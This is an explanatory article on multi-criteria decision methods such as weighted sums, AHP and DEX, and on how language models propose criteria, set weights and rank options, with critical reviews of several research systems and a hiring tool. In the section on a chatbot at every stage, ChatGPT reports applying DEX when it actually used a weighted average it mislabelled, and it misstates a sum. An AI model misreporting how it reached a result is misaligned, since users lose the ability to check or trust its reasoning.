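# Large language models in multi-criteria decision-making, and whether their weighted judgements can be made interpretable

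## How does a decision by weighted criteria work?

Multi-criteria decision-making is the branch of operations research that deals with choices involving several conflicting criteria. A manufacturer looking for a supplier wants parts that are well made, cheap and quick to arrive, but usually no supplier is best on every count. The field offers procedures for setting out such a choice, putting numbers on it and producing a ranking that others can inspect. It developed in the 1960s and 1970s around large public and industrial decisions. *Conflicting Objectives in Decisions* (Bell, Keeney and Raiffa, 1977) collected papers from an early international workshop. One compared nine possible sites for nuclear power stations in the state of Washington against six objectives. Another, on a Canadian forest pest, weighed jobs and lumber profits against the recreational value of the woods.

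People now hand choices of this kind, or parts of them, to large language models. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by making that prediction over and over, usually with some randomness. Prompting means steering it with written instructions; repeated sampling means putting the same prompt to it many times, since the answers can differ; and fine-tuning means training it further on chosen examples, which changes the numbers inside the network. (Engineers call those internal numbers "weights" too. They are not the weights of criteria.)

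### From scores to a ranking

Analysts first draw up a list of options to compare and a list of criteria to compare them by. Much of the literature calls these "alternatives" and "attributes". Bell and colleagues ask for criteria that are relevant, inclusive, non-overlapping and usable in practice, and they add that more than one set will generally meet these requirements. Analysts then give each option a numerical score for how well it does on each criterion. The scores go in a table with one row per option and one column per criterion.

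Sometimes the table alone is enough to rule out an option. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and then no choice of weights can put the dominated option ahead. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, places the check for dominance before anyone states a preference. A companion document, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), which supplements the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, has an example with four policy options and four criteria. Option A scores 100, 75, 75 and 100. Option B scores 0, 20, 0 and 0, so A dominates it. Option D scores 0 on the second criterion but is not dominated, because it has the best score on the third. In practice, checking for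 dominance usually removes the clearly inferior options but still leaves a hard choice among the rest.

The options that remain need weights. A weight says how much a given difference in score on one criterion counts against differences on the others. The commonest way of putting scores and weights together is the weighted sum:

V(a) = Σⱼ wⱼ · s(a, j)

Here s(a, j) is the score of option a on criterion j, and wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The weights add up to 1, and the option with the highest V(a) ranks first. In the Treasury supplement, weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent give option A 85 points and option C 78.5. Changing only the weights, to 20, 60, 10 and 10 per cent, puts C ahead by 83 points to 82.5.

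The result therefore depends heavily on the weights, which cannot be worked out from the scores alone. Bell and colleagues write that there is "no magic formula" for trading one value against another. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1976), which supplied much of the field's theory, describes how decision makers can arrive at such trade-offs by systematically probing their own feelings. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defined a value trade-off as how much one must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another, and he identified twelve mistakes that people frequently make in stating one. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is such a trade-off. If quality has a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.2, one point of quality is worth three points of cost.

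### Weights from pairwise comparisons

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, people answer more questions than are needed to work out their weights, so that their answers can be checked against each other. If they simply listed the weights, there would be nothing to check the list against.

The analytic hierarchy process arranges the goal, the criteria and the options in levels, and a judge compares two items at a time. On the scale in *How to make a decision* (Saaty, 1990), the judge answers 1 if two criteria matter equally, 3 if one matters moderately more than the other, 5 if strongly, 7 if very strongly and 9 if extremely, with the even numbers for compromises. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if quality gets 3 against cost, cost gets 1/3 against quality. The answers form a square table of ratios called a reciprocal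 matrix.

Suppose the manufacturer's buyer says that quality is 3 times as important as cost and 5 times as important as delivery, and that cost is twice as important as delivery. The matrix is then:

| | Quality | Cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Delivery | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 |

Saaty explains the next step with n stones whose weights, w₁ to wₙ, are known. The ratios wᵢ/wⱼ fill a matrix A. Multiplying A by the list of weights w gives n times the same list, or Aw = nw, so w is an eigenvector of A and n is its eigenvalue. Someone who has only the ratios can therefore recover the weights, up to a common factor, by finding the eigenvector. When the matrix is filled with a person's judgements, which are estimates of the ratios and contain errors, the equation becomes Aw = λmax·w, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvector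 for λmax, rescaled so that its entries add up to 1, gives the weights.

A computer can find this eigenvector by raising the matrix to higher and higher powers, adding up each row and rescaling the sums. Saaty interprets these powers as chains of comparisons. The matrix itself holds only direct comparisons, and its square includes indirect ones made through a third criterion, such as comparing quality with delivery by way of cost. Higher powers include longer chains.

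With three criteria, the weights can be worked out on a pocket calculator. *A clustering approach for pairwise comparison matrices* (Ágoston, Bozóki and Csató, 2024) describes a popular alternative to the eigenvector method that takes the geometric mean of each row. Saaty notes that for three criteria both methods give the same weights. The geometric mean of the quality row is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.466. The cost row gives 0.874 and the delivery row 0.464. Dividing each by their total, 3.804, gives weights of about 0.648 for quality, 0.230 for cost and 0.122 for delivery.

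If quality counts three times as much as cost, and cost twice as much as delivery, then quality should count six times as much as delivery, but the buyer said five. Saaty proved that λmax is never smaller than n and equals n only if all the judgements are consistent, so the excess of λmax over n measures how far they contradict one another. His consistency index is CI = (λmax − n)/(n − 1). Dividing it by the random index RI, the average CI of a large number of matrices filled in at random, gives the consistency ratio, CR = CI/RI. If CR is about 0.1 or less, Saaty accepts the weights; if it is higher, he tries to improve the judgements first. For three criteria, RI is about 0.58. The buyer's matrix has a λmax of 3.0037, so CI is about 0.0018 and CR about 0.003, well below 0.1.

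By contrast, a buyer's judgements might be circular, with quality 3 times as important as cost, cost 3 times as important as delivery, and delivery 3 times as important as quality. Here λmax is 4.33, CI is 0.667 and CR is about 1.15, so these judgements are more contradictory than those in the average random matrix. The resulting weights of one third each look reasonable, but they are identical to those of a buyer who thinks all three criteria matter equally, and only the consistency ratio distinguishes the two buyers.

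Extra comparisons also reveal simple mistakes. Ágoston and colleagues used data from an experiment in which students judged how many times larger one country on a map was than another. Their method singled out one of the 82 matrices, each covering eight countries. One comparison in it was 0.1, while the matrix representing the other 81 had 10.1. The student's own neighbouring answers (4.5 times and 2 times) implied a figure of about 9, so the student had evidently entered the comparison the wrong way round.

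The CR does not show whether the judgements are right. Someone who makes up three weights at random and reports their ratios faithfully gets a CR of zero. Practitioners also don't always treat the threshold as binding. In Saaty's main example, a family compares eight criteria for choosing a house, which takes 28 judgements, though seven would be enough if the family were perfectly consistent. Saaty computes the ranking even though the CR for these judgements is 0.169, above his limit, and four of the eight matrices comparing the houses also have CRs above it.

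### Weights and scales

AHP can produce the scores in the same way as the weights, by comparing the options in pairs under each criterion. Saaty also describes a version in which the judge rates each option separately, on grades such as "excellent" or "average" whose values come from earlier comparisons. An analyst can just as well take the weights from AHP and score the options directly. Say the buyer does this for two suppliers on a scale from 0 to 10, where a high score on cost means a low price:

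| | Quality | Cost | Delivery | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.648 | 0.230 | 0.122 | |
| Supplier A | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6.93 |
| Supplier B | 8 | 5 | 6 | 7.07 |

Neither supplier dominates the other. B wins narrowly because of its quality, and moving just over 0.02 of the weight from quality to cost would reverse the result.

Now suppose we stretch the cost scores, which run only from 5 to 9, to use the whole scale, so that 5 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 10. The prices and weights haven't changed, but A now beats B by about 1.24 points, 7.16 to 5.92.

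Stretching the cost scale made every difference in cost two and a half times as large in points, so each point now stands for a smaller difference in money and deserves a smaller weight. If the colleague had also divided the cost weight by two and a half, from 0.230 to 0.092, B would have kept its lead of exactly 0.13. "Cost has a weight of 23 per cent" therefore has no meaning unless we know what the bottom and top of the cost scale stand for.

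This matters because rescaling scores, as the colleague did, is common practice. The Treasury supplement has analysts do it to every criterion, giving the worst option 0 and the best 100. With the buyer's old weights and all three criteria rescaled to run from 0 to 10, B wins again, by 6.48 to 3.52. Nobody would hire a third supplier that scores 1 on quality, 5 on cost and 6 on delivery, because B dominates it. But including that supplier widens the range on quality, so A's 6, which had been the worst score and counted as 0, now counts as 7.1, and A beats B by 8.15 to 6.48.

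To remedy this, the Treasury supplement ties the weights to the ranges and forbids analysts to derive them from importance alone. In its example of a family buying a car, safety is important, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should get a low weight. Otherwise the stretched scale turns a trivial difference into 100 points and then multiplies it by a large number. In the recommended procedure, swing weighting, the participants first choose the criterion whose swing from worst to best matters most and give it a weight of 100. They then judge the swing on every other criterion against it, so one that matters half as much gets 50. If the ranges change, they have to judge the swings again.

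Another solution is to fix the ends of the scale independently of the options being compared. *Benefits of global scaling in multicriteria decision analysis* illustrates this with a price scale that runs from $4,000 to $6,000, the prices that the decision maker values at 0 and 10, and interpolates the values in between. Adding a very poor option does not change this scale.

People do not adjust their weights to the range of each criterion on their own. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments from 1995 that tested three ways of asking for weights. When people rated the importance of criteria directly, their weights did not change with the width of the ranges. With swing weighting and trade-off questions, the weights did change, but by less than the theory requires. Trade-off questions also led people to put more weight on the most important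 criterion than the other two methods did. The way the question is asked therefore affects the weights, even where the preferences are presumably the same.

AHP seems open to this objection, since judges state how many times more important one criterion is than another without being given a range for either. Saaty has a partial answer. He scorns analysts who assign arbitrary numbers under each criterion, normalise them and add them up, which he calls "number crunching". In AHP proper, the scores under a criterion are shares that add up to 1. Three equally safe cars get a third each, so safety doesn't affect their ranking, however large its weight. This resolves the car buyer's problem but helps less with the supplier example. A judge who says that quality is three times as important as cost must have some difference in quality and some difference in cost in mind, and the question does not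 specify which differences to compare.

### What the sum assumes, and methods that do without it

Even with well-defined weights, adding up is legitimate only under a condition that Keeney and Raiffa discuss under the name of mutual preferential independence. It requires that the trade-offs people make among any group of criteria do not depend on how the options do on the rest. Dyer and Smith (2022), in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, take this condition as enough to ensure an additive form. (Strictly, the result needs at least three criteria that matter and some technical assumptions besides.)

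The condition can fail in ordinary cases. A buyer will pay a lot for quick delivery of replacements if a supplier's parts often break, but would rather save the money if they rarely do. The rate of exchange between cost and delivery then depends on quality, so no fixed set of weights can represent it. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, warn that criteria that are not genuinely independent can be "a serious trap for the unwary analyst". According to the Treasury supplement, a practical sign of this problem is that someone asked for a score on one criterion replies that it depends on another.

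A weighted sum also lets strengths on some criteria make up for a weakness on any other. In Saaty's example, the family gave financing a third of the total weight, far more than most of the other criteria. House A had by far the worst financing of the three, with a share of 0.072 against 0.650 for House B. It still came first overall, by 0.396 to 0.341, because it was larger and in a better neighbourhood, and Saaty reports that the family bought it. Whether this was a sensible compromise depends on whether they could afford the interest, but a weighted sum cannot rule out a house for falling below a minimum on one criterion.

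Several families of methods work differently. TOPSIS constructs an ideal option from the best score on each criterion and a worst option from the worst scores, then ranks the real options by how close they are to the ideal and how far from the worst. Bell and colleagues describe the underlying idea of choosing the option nearest to an unattainable ideal, and point out that the analyst still has to choose the weights in the distance formula. With the buyer's weights and the usual TOPSIS normalisation, B lies 0.09 from the ideal and A 0.13, so B wins here too. Outranking methods, which began with Bernard Roy's work in France in the 1960s, compare options two at a time and test whether there is a good enough case that one is at least as good as the other. The ELECTRE methods accept that claim if the criteria supporting it carry enough of the weight and there is no overwhelming objection on the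 other criteria. Quality alone gives B a share of 0.648, which would pass a threshold of 0.6. But if the buyer refuses any shortfall of more than 3 points on cost, the claim for B is blocked. A's share of 0.352 is too small to support the opposite claim, so the method leaves the two suppliers unranked. PROMETHEE, another outranking method, turns each difference in score into a degree of preference between 0 and 1, and ranks the options by the weighted balance of preferences for and against them. DEX replaces numerical scores with verbal grades and tables of if-then rules, for instance that a supplier with poor quality is unacceptable at any price, so anyone who disputes a result can look up the rule that produced it.

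## Which parts of the decision are given to language models?

Researchers have tried language models on all five jobs in the procedure described above. Some systems give the model one job and leave the rest to people or ordinary software, while others give it all five.

| Job | What the model receives | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing criteria | A goal in plain words, sometimes with documents | A list of criteria, often arranged in levels |
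| Collecting facts and scoring | The options and the criteria | Facts about each option, or a score on each criterion |
| Setting weights | The criteria and a description of what matters | Weights, or comparisons that software turns into weights |
| Aggregating | The scores and weights, or just the options | A ranking or a winner |
| Explaining | The ranking and whatever led to it | Written reasons |

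### Proposing criteria

Language models have impressed decision analysts most by drawing up criteria, which is slow work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) told ChatGPT and DeepSeek that they were thinking of buying an electric car in Slovenia for up to €35,000, and asked for criteria. DeepSeek returned eight groups, from range and charging speed to resale value, with details such as whether the car has a heat pump and whether a local dealer can service it. The three researchers, who have worked with the DEX decision method for decades, consider help with criteria the most important contribution of language models to the field. They think it can save days or even weeks, although the user still has to check the list.

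When a language model lists criteria from a short request, it tends to include what most people care about. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *CritLens*, a system that compares such a list with customer reviews. One of the experts who helped them, a vice president for procurement at a technology company, asked for all-in-one printers for a team working from home. GPT-5.2 returned 5 broad criteria divided into 15 narrower ones. CritLens cuts the reviews into snippets, groups those with similar meanings and asks the model which criterion, if any, each group is about. Only 59.1 per cent of the snippets fell under one of the 15 criteria. The vice president looked at 158 of the others and found that most were about clogged or failing printheads. Adding a criterion for printhead reliability moved the second-ranked printer to first.

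Leaving out a criterion has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so a short list of criteria can determine the result before anyone has discussed weights. The criteria are not meant to cover everything in the reviews, which also contain stories and complaints about the courier. After 13 rounds of changes, coverage had risen only to 68.3 per cent, but the order of the top three printers was no longer changing.

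The model also proposed criteria that the reviews did not cover. For a business trip to Paris, four of its hotel criteria, including meeting facilities and distance to meetings, matched no review snippets. The expert running the test deleted them, and Wu and colleagues call them "hallucinated criteria". That label seems too harsh, because business travellers may well care how far they have to travel to their meetings, and a map would show the distance. The lack of matching snippets shows only that CritLens could not score the hotels on that criterion.

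### Scores and weights

Once the criteria for the car were settled, the chatbots in the DEX study searched the web and listed cars on sale, with prices before and after the state subsidy. Bohanec and colleagues rate this the chatbots' second most important contribution. They found that the data were often old even when newer sources existed, and that the search was much more arbitrary if the criteria and their scales had not been fixed first.

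To score a product on a criterion, CritLens averages the star ratings of the reviews that mention that criterion, rather than asking the model for a score. These ratings are for the whole product, so a five-star review that complains about paper jams still counts as five stars for the printer's paper handling. An earlier system from the same university, described in *Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), has the model do the scoring and most of the other work.

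The user of Retrieval Augmented Decision-Making (RAD) supplies reference documents, a description of the decision and the options. The system finds the most relevant passages, and the model extracts a criterion from each one. The model then judges, for every pair of criteria, whether one directly influences the other, and software uses the answers to arrange the criteria in levels. To set the weights, one instance of the model acts as a manager. It picks five relevant fields and assigns each to another instance, which acts as an expert in that field and ranks the criteria by importance, with reasons. The manager checks the reasons and averages the rankings, and AHP turns the average order into weights. The model scores each option on each criterion from 1 to 9, and a weighted sum ranks the options. The model then uses all of this material to write a report on each option's strengths and weaknesses.

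Wu and colleagues tested the system, running on DeepSeek-V3, with seven pairs of good and bad prompts from an OpenAI guide. It scored the good prompt higher in five pairs. Because the scores and weights were recorded, the researchers could see what had gone wrong in the other two. The documents the system drew its criteria from did not mention what made the good prompt better, such as using punctuation to separate an instruction from its context. The same was true of one of the five pairs it got right, where the good prompt scored higher because of a different criterion.

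The evidence for the weights is weaker. In a further test with 30 invented decisions about electric vehicles and wildlife protection, a judge model compared RAD's weights with an altered set and chose RAD's in 67 per cent of the vehicle comparisons and 74 per cent of the wildlife ones. The judge was also DeepSeek-V3, so these figures may mostly measure the model's consistency with itself.

RAD also has the problem of scales. It grades each option separately using Saaty's numbers, which he meant for comparing two things, and doesn't tie a 1 or a 9 to any particular price or quality. The expert instances rank the criteria by importance alone, which the Treasury supplement forbids. A ranking doesn't show how much more important the first criterion is than the second, so those ratios come from the method used to convert the ranking to weights.

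*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026), a study of healthcare operations, describes another way to obtain the weights, a procedure by Vahidnia in which several instances of a model each propose a set. Software then removes the outliers and moves the rest towards the average until a standard measure of agreement stabilises. This agreement is poor evidence that the weights are right, because the procedure would produce it from almost any set of numbers.

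CritLens has a language model make AHP's pairwise comparisons. Across 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance, GPT-5.2 filled in 117 matrices, and only 67 had a consistency ratio of 0.1 or less. Wu and colleagues then ran a program that changes the comparisons until they are consistent enough, while keeping the weights as close as possible to the originals. All 117 passed, but a repaired matrix can still contain bad judgements. Doc2AHP, another system they discuss, finds the criteria in documents and also has a model fill in the comparisons.

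Some researchers use language models only to score the options and get the weights another way. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), the weights come from statistical differences in the data, which the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) converts into ratios. These weights don't depend on the model's judgement of what matters, but they may not reflect what the decision maker wants. Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, also have models score the options and take the weights from AHP. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) applies AHP mainly to legal decisions.

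### From written priorities to a choice

Most people find it easier to describe what they want than to put numbers on it. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests two ways of using a language model to choose one option from a long list, based on a user's written description of what they want. In both, the model receives a role (such as university registrar), definitions of the criteria, the user's priorities, one or more options and a format for its answer.

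In the first version, LISTEN-U, the model sets the weights. Software rescales each numerical criterion to run from 0 to 1, calculates each option's weighted sum and selects the highest-scoring option. The model then receives a full description of that option, including its actual price, and is prompted for better weights. Suppose a traveller wants a cheap flight that arrives in time for a good night's sleep, and the first weights select a very cheap one that lands at two in the morning. The model can then put more weight on arrival time, and the software ranks all the flights again. The model sets its first weights before it is shown any flights, so it lacks the ranges that swing weighting requires. It can correct the weights in later rounds, though it is shown only one flight at a time.

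LISTEN-T runs a tournament instead of using weights. Software draws batches of options at random, and the model picks the best option in each batch and then chooses among the winners. The main tests used 24 batches of 32 options, followed by a final. One task was to choose among 4,938 university exam timetables. With these settings, each timetable has only about a one in seven chance of appearing in any of the batches, so the tournament will usually miss the best one however well the model chooses.

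Jovine and colleagues ran both versions on Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, neither close to the strongest models of 2026. Besides the exams, the tasks were two flight searches and a choice of headphones. For each task, someone with experience of it wrote down their priorities and ranked 11 to 16 favourites by hand. Both versions tended to match these rankings more closely than choosing at random, weighting the numerical criteria equally, or asking the model to rank the whole list at once.

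LISTEN-U did best where a weighted sum could express what the person wanted. To measure this, the researchers generated 10,000 random sets of weights for each task and counted how often the top-scoring option was among the person's favourites. This happened 34 per cent of the time for the easier flight search, but only 0.15 per cent for the exams. For the headphones, the figure was 5.5 per cent when the description included firm requirements, such as a battery life of at least 30 hours, and 24.4 per cent when it contained only preferences. LISTEN-U performed much better with the preferences-only description, while LISTEN-T did about equally well with both. Unlike a weighted sum, a model choosing directly can at least try to enforce a firm requirement.

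The researchers also removed the user's priorities from the request. This generally made Llama's choices worse, but it made no clear difference to Gemini's in most of the tests. A recommendation can therefore appear to follow a user's wishes when the model would have made much the same one without knowing them.

*ID-GMLM*, by Meng, Meng and colleagues, gives the language model a much smaller part. The model is GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the work appeared in 2025. It receives a description of the decision, some of the data and a comment on each criterion, for instance that it is extremely important, and writes a short assessment of how much each criterion matters. Another program turns these assessments into numbers, and a small neural network adjusts them. A graph neural network produces the ranking. It links each option to the most similar ones and learns from examples with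 known grades how to order the rest.

On five of six public datasets, ID-GMLM ordered pairs of options correctly more often than four rival methods did. But when Meng and colleagues replaced the language model's weights with equal ones, this accuracy fell by only about 0.6 per cent on average, and with random weights it fell by 0.7 per cent. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also means that the language model contributed very little to the ranking, so its assessments of the criteria would be a poor guide to why one option ranked above another.

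### A chatbot at every stage

In an ordinary chat, unlike in the systems above, no separate software stores the scores and weights or does the arithmetic, so the model has to keep track of everything itself. Bohanec and colleagues took ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 through all eight stages of a DEX analysis of the car purchase, in parallel sessions on 6 June 2025. They assessed the answers subjectively, as experienced analysts, and did not repeat the prompts systematically, so their study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often errors occur.

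The chatbots did well in the early stages. After listing the criteria, they proposed grades for each one (DeepSeek called a price above €34,000 "high") and arranged the criteria in a tree. ChatGPT's tree had 20 points where grades from a lower level combine into one at a higher level. The authors compare the structures to the work of the best university students.

Each of those 20 points needs its own table of rules. ChatGPT could write valid rules, such as one that rates the purchase cost as low when the net price is €25,000 to €30,000 and the registration fee is low. But these rules reflect general preferences the model learned from its training data, so the buyer has to check and correct them. A chat is poorly suited to doing this for 20 tables, because their contents can change from one prompt to the next even when the user refers to them by name.

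The chatbots then found five cars and graded four as good and the Fiat 500e as adequate. ChatGPT's summary looked like an analyst's work, but it graded the Citroën ë-C4 "adequate–good" on capability, which was not a grade on the scale.

When ChatGPT was then asked how it had applied the method, it mentioned only three rule tables. At the higher levels, it said, it had turned the grades into numbers from 4 to 1 and averaged them with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which it described as "simple equal weights". This is a weighted average, not DEX, so one bad grade could no longer rule a car out. In another session, ChatGPT wrote out a weighted sum that comes to 3.2 but gave the answer as 3.15.

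In the last stage, ChatGPT was asked what would have to change for the Fiat to become a good car. It suggested a larger boot, more room in the back, approval for towing and roof loads, and faster charging. The paper describes these suggestions as informative, but ChatGPT had again not used the DEX rules.

Bohanec and colleagues recommend chatbots for suggesting criteria, collecting data on the options and drafting explanations, and specialised software for the rules and calculations. They found a way to transfer the criteria from the chat to their own program, DEXiWin. The chatbots could not produce a usable file from an example, but could from a formal description of the format, and a script then did the final conversion. The successors to both chatbots may follow the method more reliably. A calculator would prevent the arithmetic slip, but a change of method is harder to notice because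 the answer still looks like the result of a DEX analysis.

### Asking for a ranking outright

The simplest approach is to describe the options and ask the model to rank them. Suppose the buyer from the previous section does this with the two suppliers, and the model puts B first. Four things remain hidden:

- Which criteria counted. The model may have ignored delivery, or favoured B because it is better known.
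- The scores. The buyer gave B an 8 for quality, but the model may have seen little difference between the two.
- The weights. B's lead was narrow on the buyer's own figures, and the model may have balanced quality against cost quite differently.
- The rule that combined them. The model may have weighed everything up, or simply rejected A for falling below some minimum on quality.

Many combinations of these would put B first, so the buyer cannot tell from the ranking which fixed combination the model used, if any. Asking for numbers doesn't necessarily help. Wu and colleagues compared RAD with GraphRAG, which answers questions from a network of facts extracted from documents. GraphRAG could score the options, but most of its scores were general and could not be traced to particular criteria. LISTEN-T has the same gaps because every round of its tournament is a direct choice, and its record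 shows which option won each batch but not why.

This may not matter for small purchases. Bohanec and colleagues think chatbots are good companions for someone choosing a phone, and one of the eight students who tried CritLens preferred a chat for minor decisions. It matters more when someone has to defend the choice. The vice president who tested CritLens needs to justify purchases to management. The vice president said the team had tried ChatGPT on product reviews, but its reports were "too generic" and left out the details that mattered.

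### Use in practice

That team's experiment was real use, though informal and disappointing. The systems described so far are mostly demonstrations. RAD and ID-GMLM were run on documents and datasets, LISTEN was run on four prepared tasks, and CritLens was tried by its expert advisers and eight students. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multicriteria Decision-Making for Supplier Selection* (2026) comes closer to business practice because it uses data on 362 Vietnamese textile and clothing companies. Its method combines weighted scoring with written assessments from DistilGPT-2, a very small model by current standards. This is still a test on company data rather than a case of a buyer relying on the method to choose a supplier.

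Hiring is the clearest case of deployment. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant is an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a series of steps with some independence. AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* dates the release to 29 October 2024. The recruiting newsletter ERE Weekly reports that a handful of customers were piloting the product that month and that it became generally available in September 2025.

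Recruiters give LinkedIn's AI assistant a job description and notes from the hiring manager, and it turns them into a list of qualifications and finds candidates whose profiles match, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*. *LinkedIn’s Talent Solution*, by the analyst firm Brandon Hall Group, adds that the assistant evaluates profiles and CVs against the qualifications and explains why each shortlisted candidate fits. The assistant also adapts its recommendations to the recruiter's feedback and selections.

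Hiring Assistant therefore proposes criteria, assesses the options and explains the results in decisions that affect people's livelihoods. A recruiter cannot tell from an explanation of why a candidate fits how much weight a missing qualification had relative to long experience, or why someone else was not shortlisted. If the recommendations change with feedback, the trade-offs behind them may also change, even though no one has set a new weight.

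Bohanec and colleagues mention a more limited use in 1000minds, a commercial decision program whose assistant uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria and options. The user still makes the trade-offs, because the program's underlying method, PAPRIKA, derives the weights from the user's own choices between pairs of hypothetical options.

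## How close do models come to human experts?

Researchers usually test whether a language model can stand in for an expert by giving both the same decision and measuring how often they agree. They have compared final choices, lists of criteria and weights. Choices are the easiest to compare, so most of the evidence is about them, even where the researchers were mainly interested in the weights.

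### Legal questions

*Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, by Han, Benamara and Zaraté, tests whether models answer legal questions better when they have to follow AHP. It uses five tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems with known answers. One is to classify trademarks, such as "Salt" for packages of sodium chloride, which is generic. Another is to decide whether a contract, such as one for the sale of a microwave, falls under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in the United States, or under common law. The other three concern judges' ethics, the function of a paragraph in a court decision, and whether a clause in a privacy policy is relevant to a user's question.

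Ten pairs of master's students in law treated each question as a decision between the possible answers. They listed three to seven criteria, compared them two at a time on Saaty's scale, calculated the weights and chose the answer with the highest total. Each pair covered two tasks, producing 20 sets of annotations. After practising on about 450 questions under the guidance of a specialist in multi-criteria decision-making, the students did another 75 on their own, 15 from each task.

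Han and colleagues discarded 12 of the 20 sets. They kept a set only if its criteria were valid, there were enough criteria to check for consistency, and the consistency ratio was below 0.1. No set for privacy policies met these conditions, which left 60 questions, and the task on court decisions relied on a single pair of students. People with legal training, written guidelines and plenty of practice therefore failed to produce usable weights more often than they succeeded. Wu and colleagues' CritLens test covered other decisions, but more than half of GPT-5.2's matrices passed the same check, so the model was not obviously worse than people at this step.

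The models in the legal study did not have to pass any such check. None of their prompts asks for a consistency ratio, and the authors leave automatic checks of consistency to future work. They tried AHP in four versions:

- AHP instructions. One prompt tells the model to choose three to five criteria, compare them, score the answers and give a ranking, all in one reply.
- Single agent. The same work takes three turns of a conversation: criteria first, then weights and scores, then the final calculation.
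- Manual agents. Four instances of the model work in sequence. They summarise how each answer relates to the question, propose criteria, compare the criteria and pick an answer.
- Automatic agents. A coordinating instance divides up the work and creates specialist instances to suit the question.

The paper describes the last step of the manual version as a weighted sum. But the prompt for that step only instructs the model to identify the best answer, given the weights, and explain it briefly. It includes no instruction to produce scores or a sum, so the answer need not follow from the weights.

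For comparison, each model also answered the questions from an ordinary prompt without AHP. Every version included the same five to eight worked examples. The models were all small and dated from 2023 and 2024. The table shows how often they gave LegalBench's answer:

| Model | Without AHP | AHP instructions | Single agent | Manual agents | Automatic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 36.7% | not tested |
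| Llama-3-8B | 68.3% | 53.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.3% | 78.3% | 70.0% | 61.7% | 81.7% |

Han and colleagues write in the abstract that their method "significantly improves alignment with expert judgments". The table gives that claim little support. Of the 14 results with AHP, 12 are worse than the same model's result without it, some by 25 points or more. Only GPT-4o-mini improved, and only in two of the four versions.

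Even that improvement is small. GPT-4o-mini answered 44 of the 60 questions correctly without AHP, 47 with AHP instructions and 49 with automatic agents. The automatic agents did worse by one question on trademarks, so their net gain of five over no AHP means that at least six answers changed from wrong to right and at least one from right to wrong. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in eight. The whole net gain comes from the task on court decisions, where GPT-4o-mini went from 7 right answers out of 15 to 12. The students' answers matched LegalBench's on only 9 of those 15.

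The students' answers matched LegalBench's on 50 of the 60 questions, so GPT-4o-mini with automatic agents did about as well. That is a respectable result for a small model, but it reveals little about weights. Whether "Salt" is a generic name for salt, for example, has a correct answer that someone can know without weighing conflicting criteria.

The authors also compared the models with the students' own decisions, which is closer to the claim in the abstract. But this comparison has no results for models without AHP, so it can't show that AHP improved agreement. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the students 80.0 per cent of the time with AHP instructions and only 69.3 per cent with automatic agents, the version that had come closest to LegalBench. Most of the percentages fit 75 questions rather than 60, so the comparison apparently includes annotations that the authors had rejected.

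Ranking the versions by their criteria gives a different order again. For each of 75 questions, a judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, chose whether the AHP instructions, the single agent or the manual agents had produced the criteria closest to the students'. It chose the single agent most often for three of the four models, including 47 times for Mistral-7B and 40 times for GPT-4o-mini. Yet Mistral-7B answered 43.3 per cent of the questions correctly with the single agent, against 66.7 per cent with the AHP instructions, whose criteria the judge chose nine times. A model can therefore produce criteria closer to the students' and still answer fewer questions correctly, although the closest of the three lists need not have been close. The study does not compare the models' weights with the students'.

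In a test outside law, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini ordered the top ten universities from two published rankings. Agreement with each ranking was measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. On the QS World University Rankings, automatic AHP agents raised GPT-4o-mini's tau from 0.378 to 0.422 and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.244 to 0.200. Ten universities make 45 pairs, so each of these changes amounts to a single pair. On the U.S. News ranking, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 0.378 to 0.600, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.689 to 0.600. With two gains and two losses, these results are weak evidence for the "meaningful portability" reported in the paper.

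### Training a model on the answers

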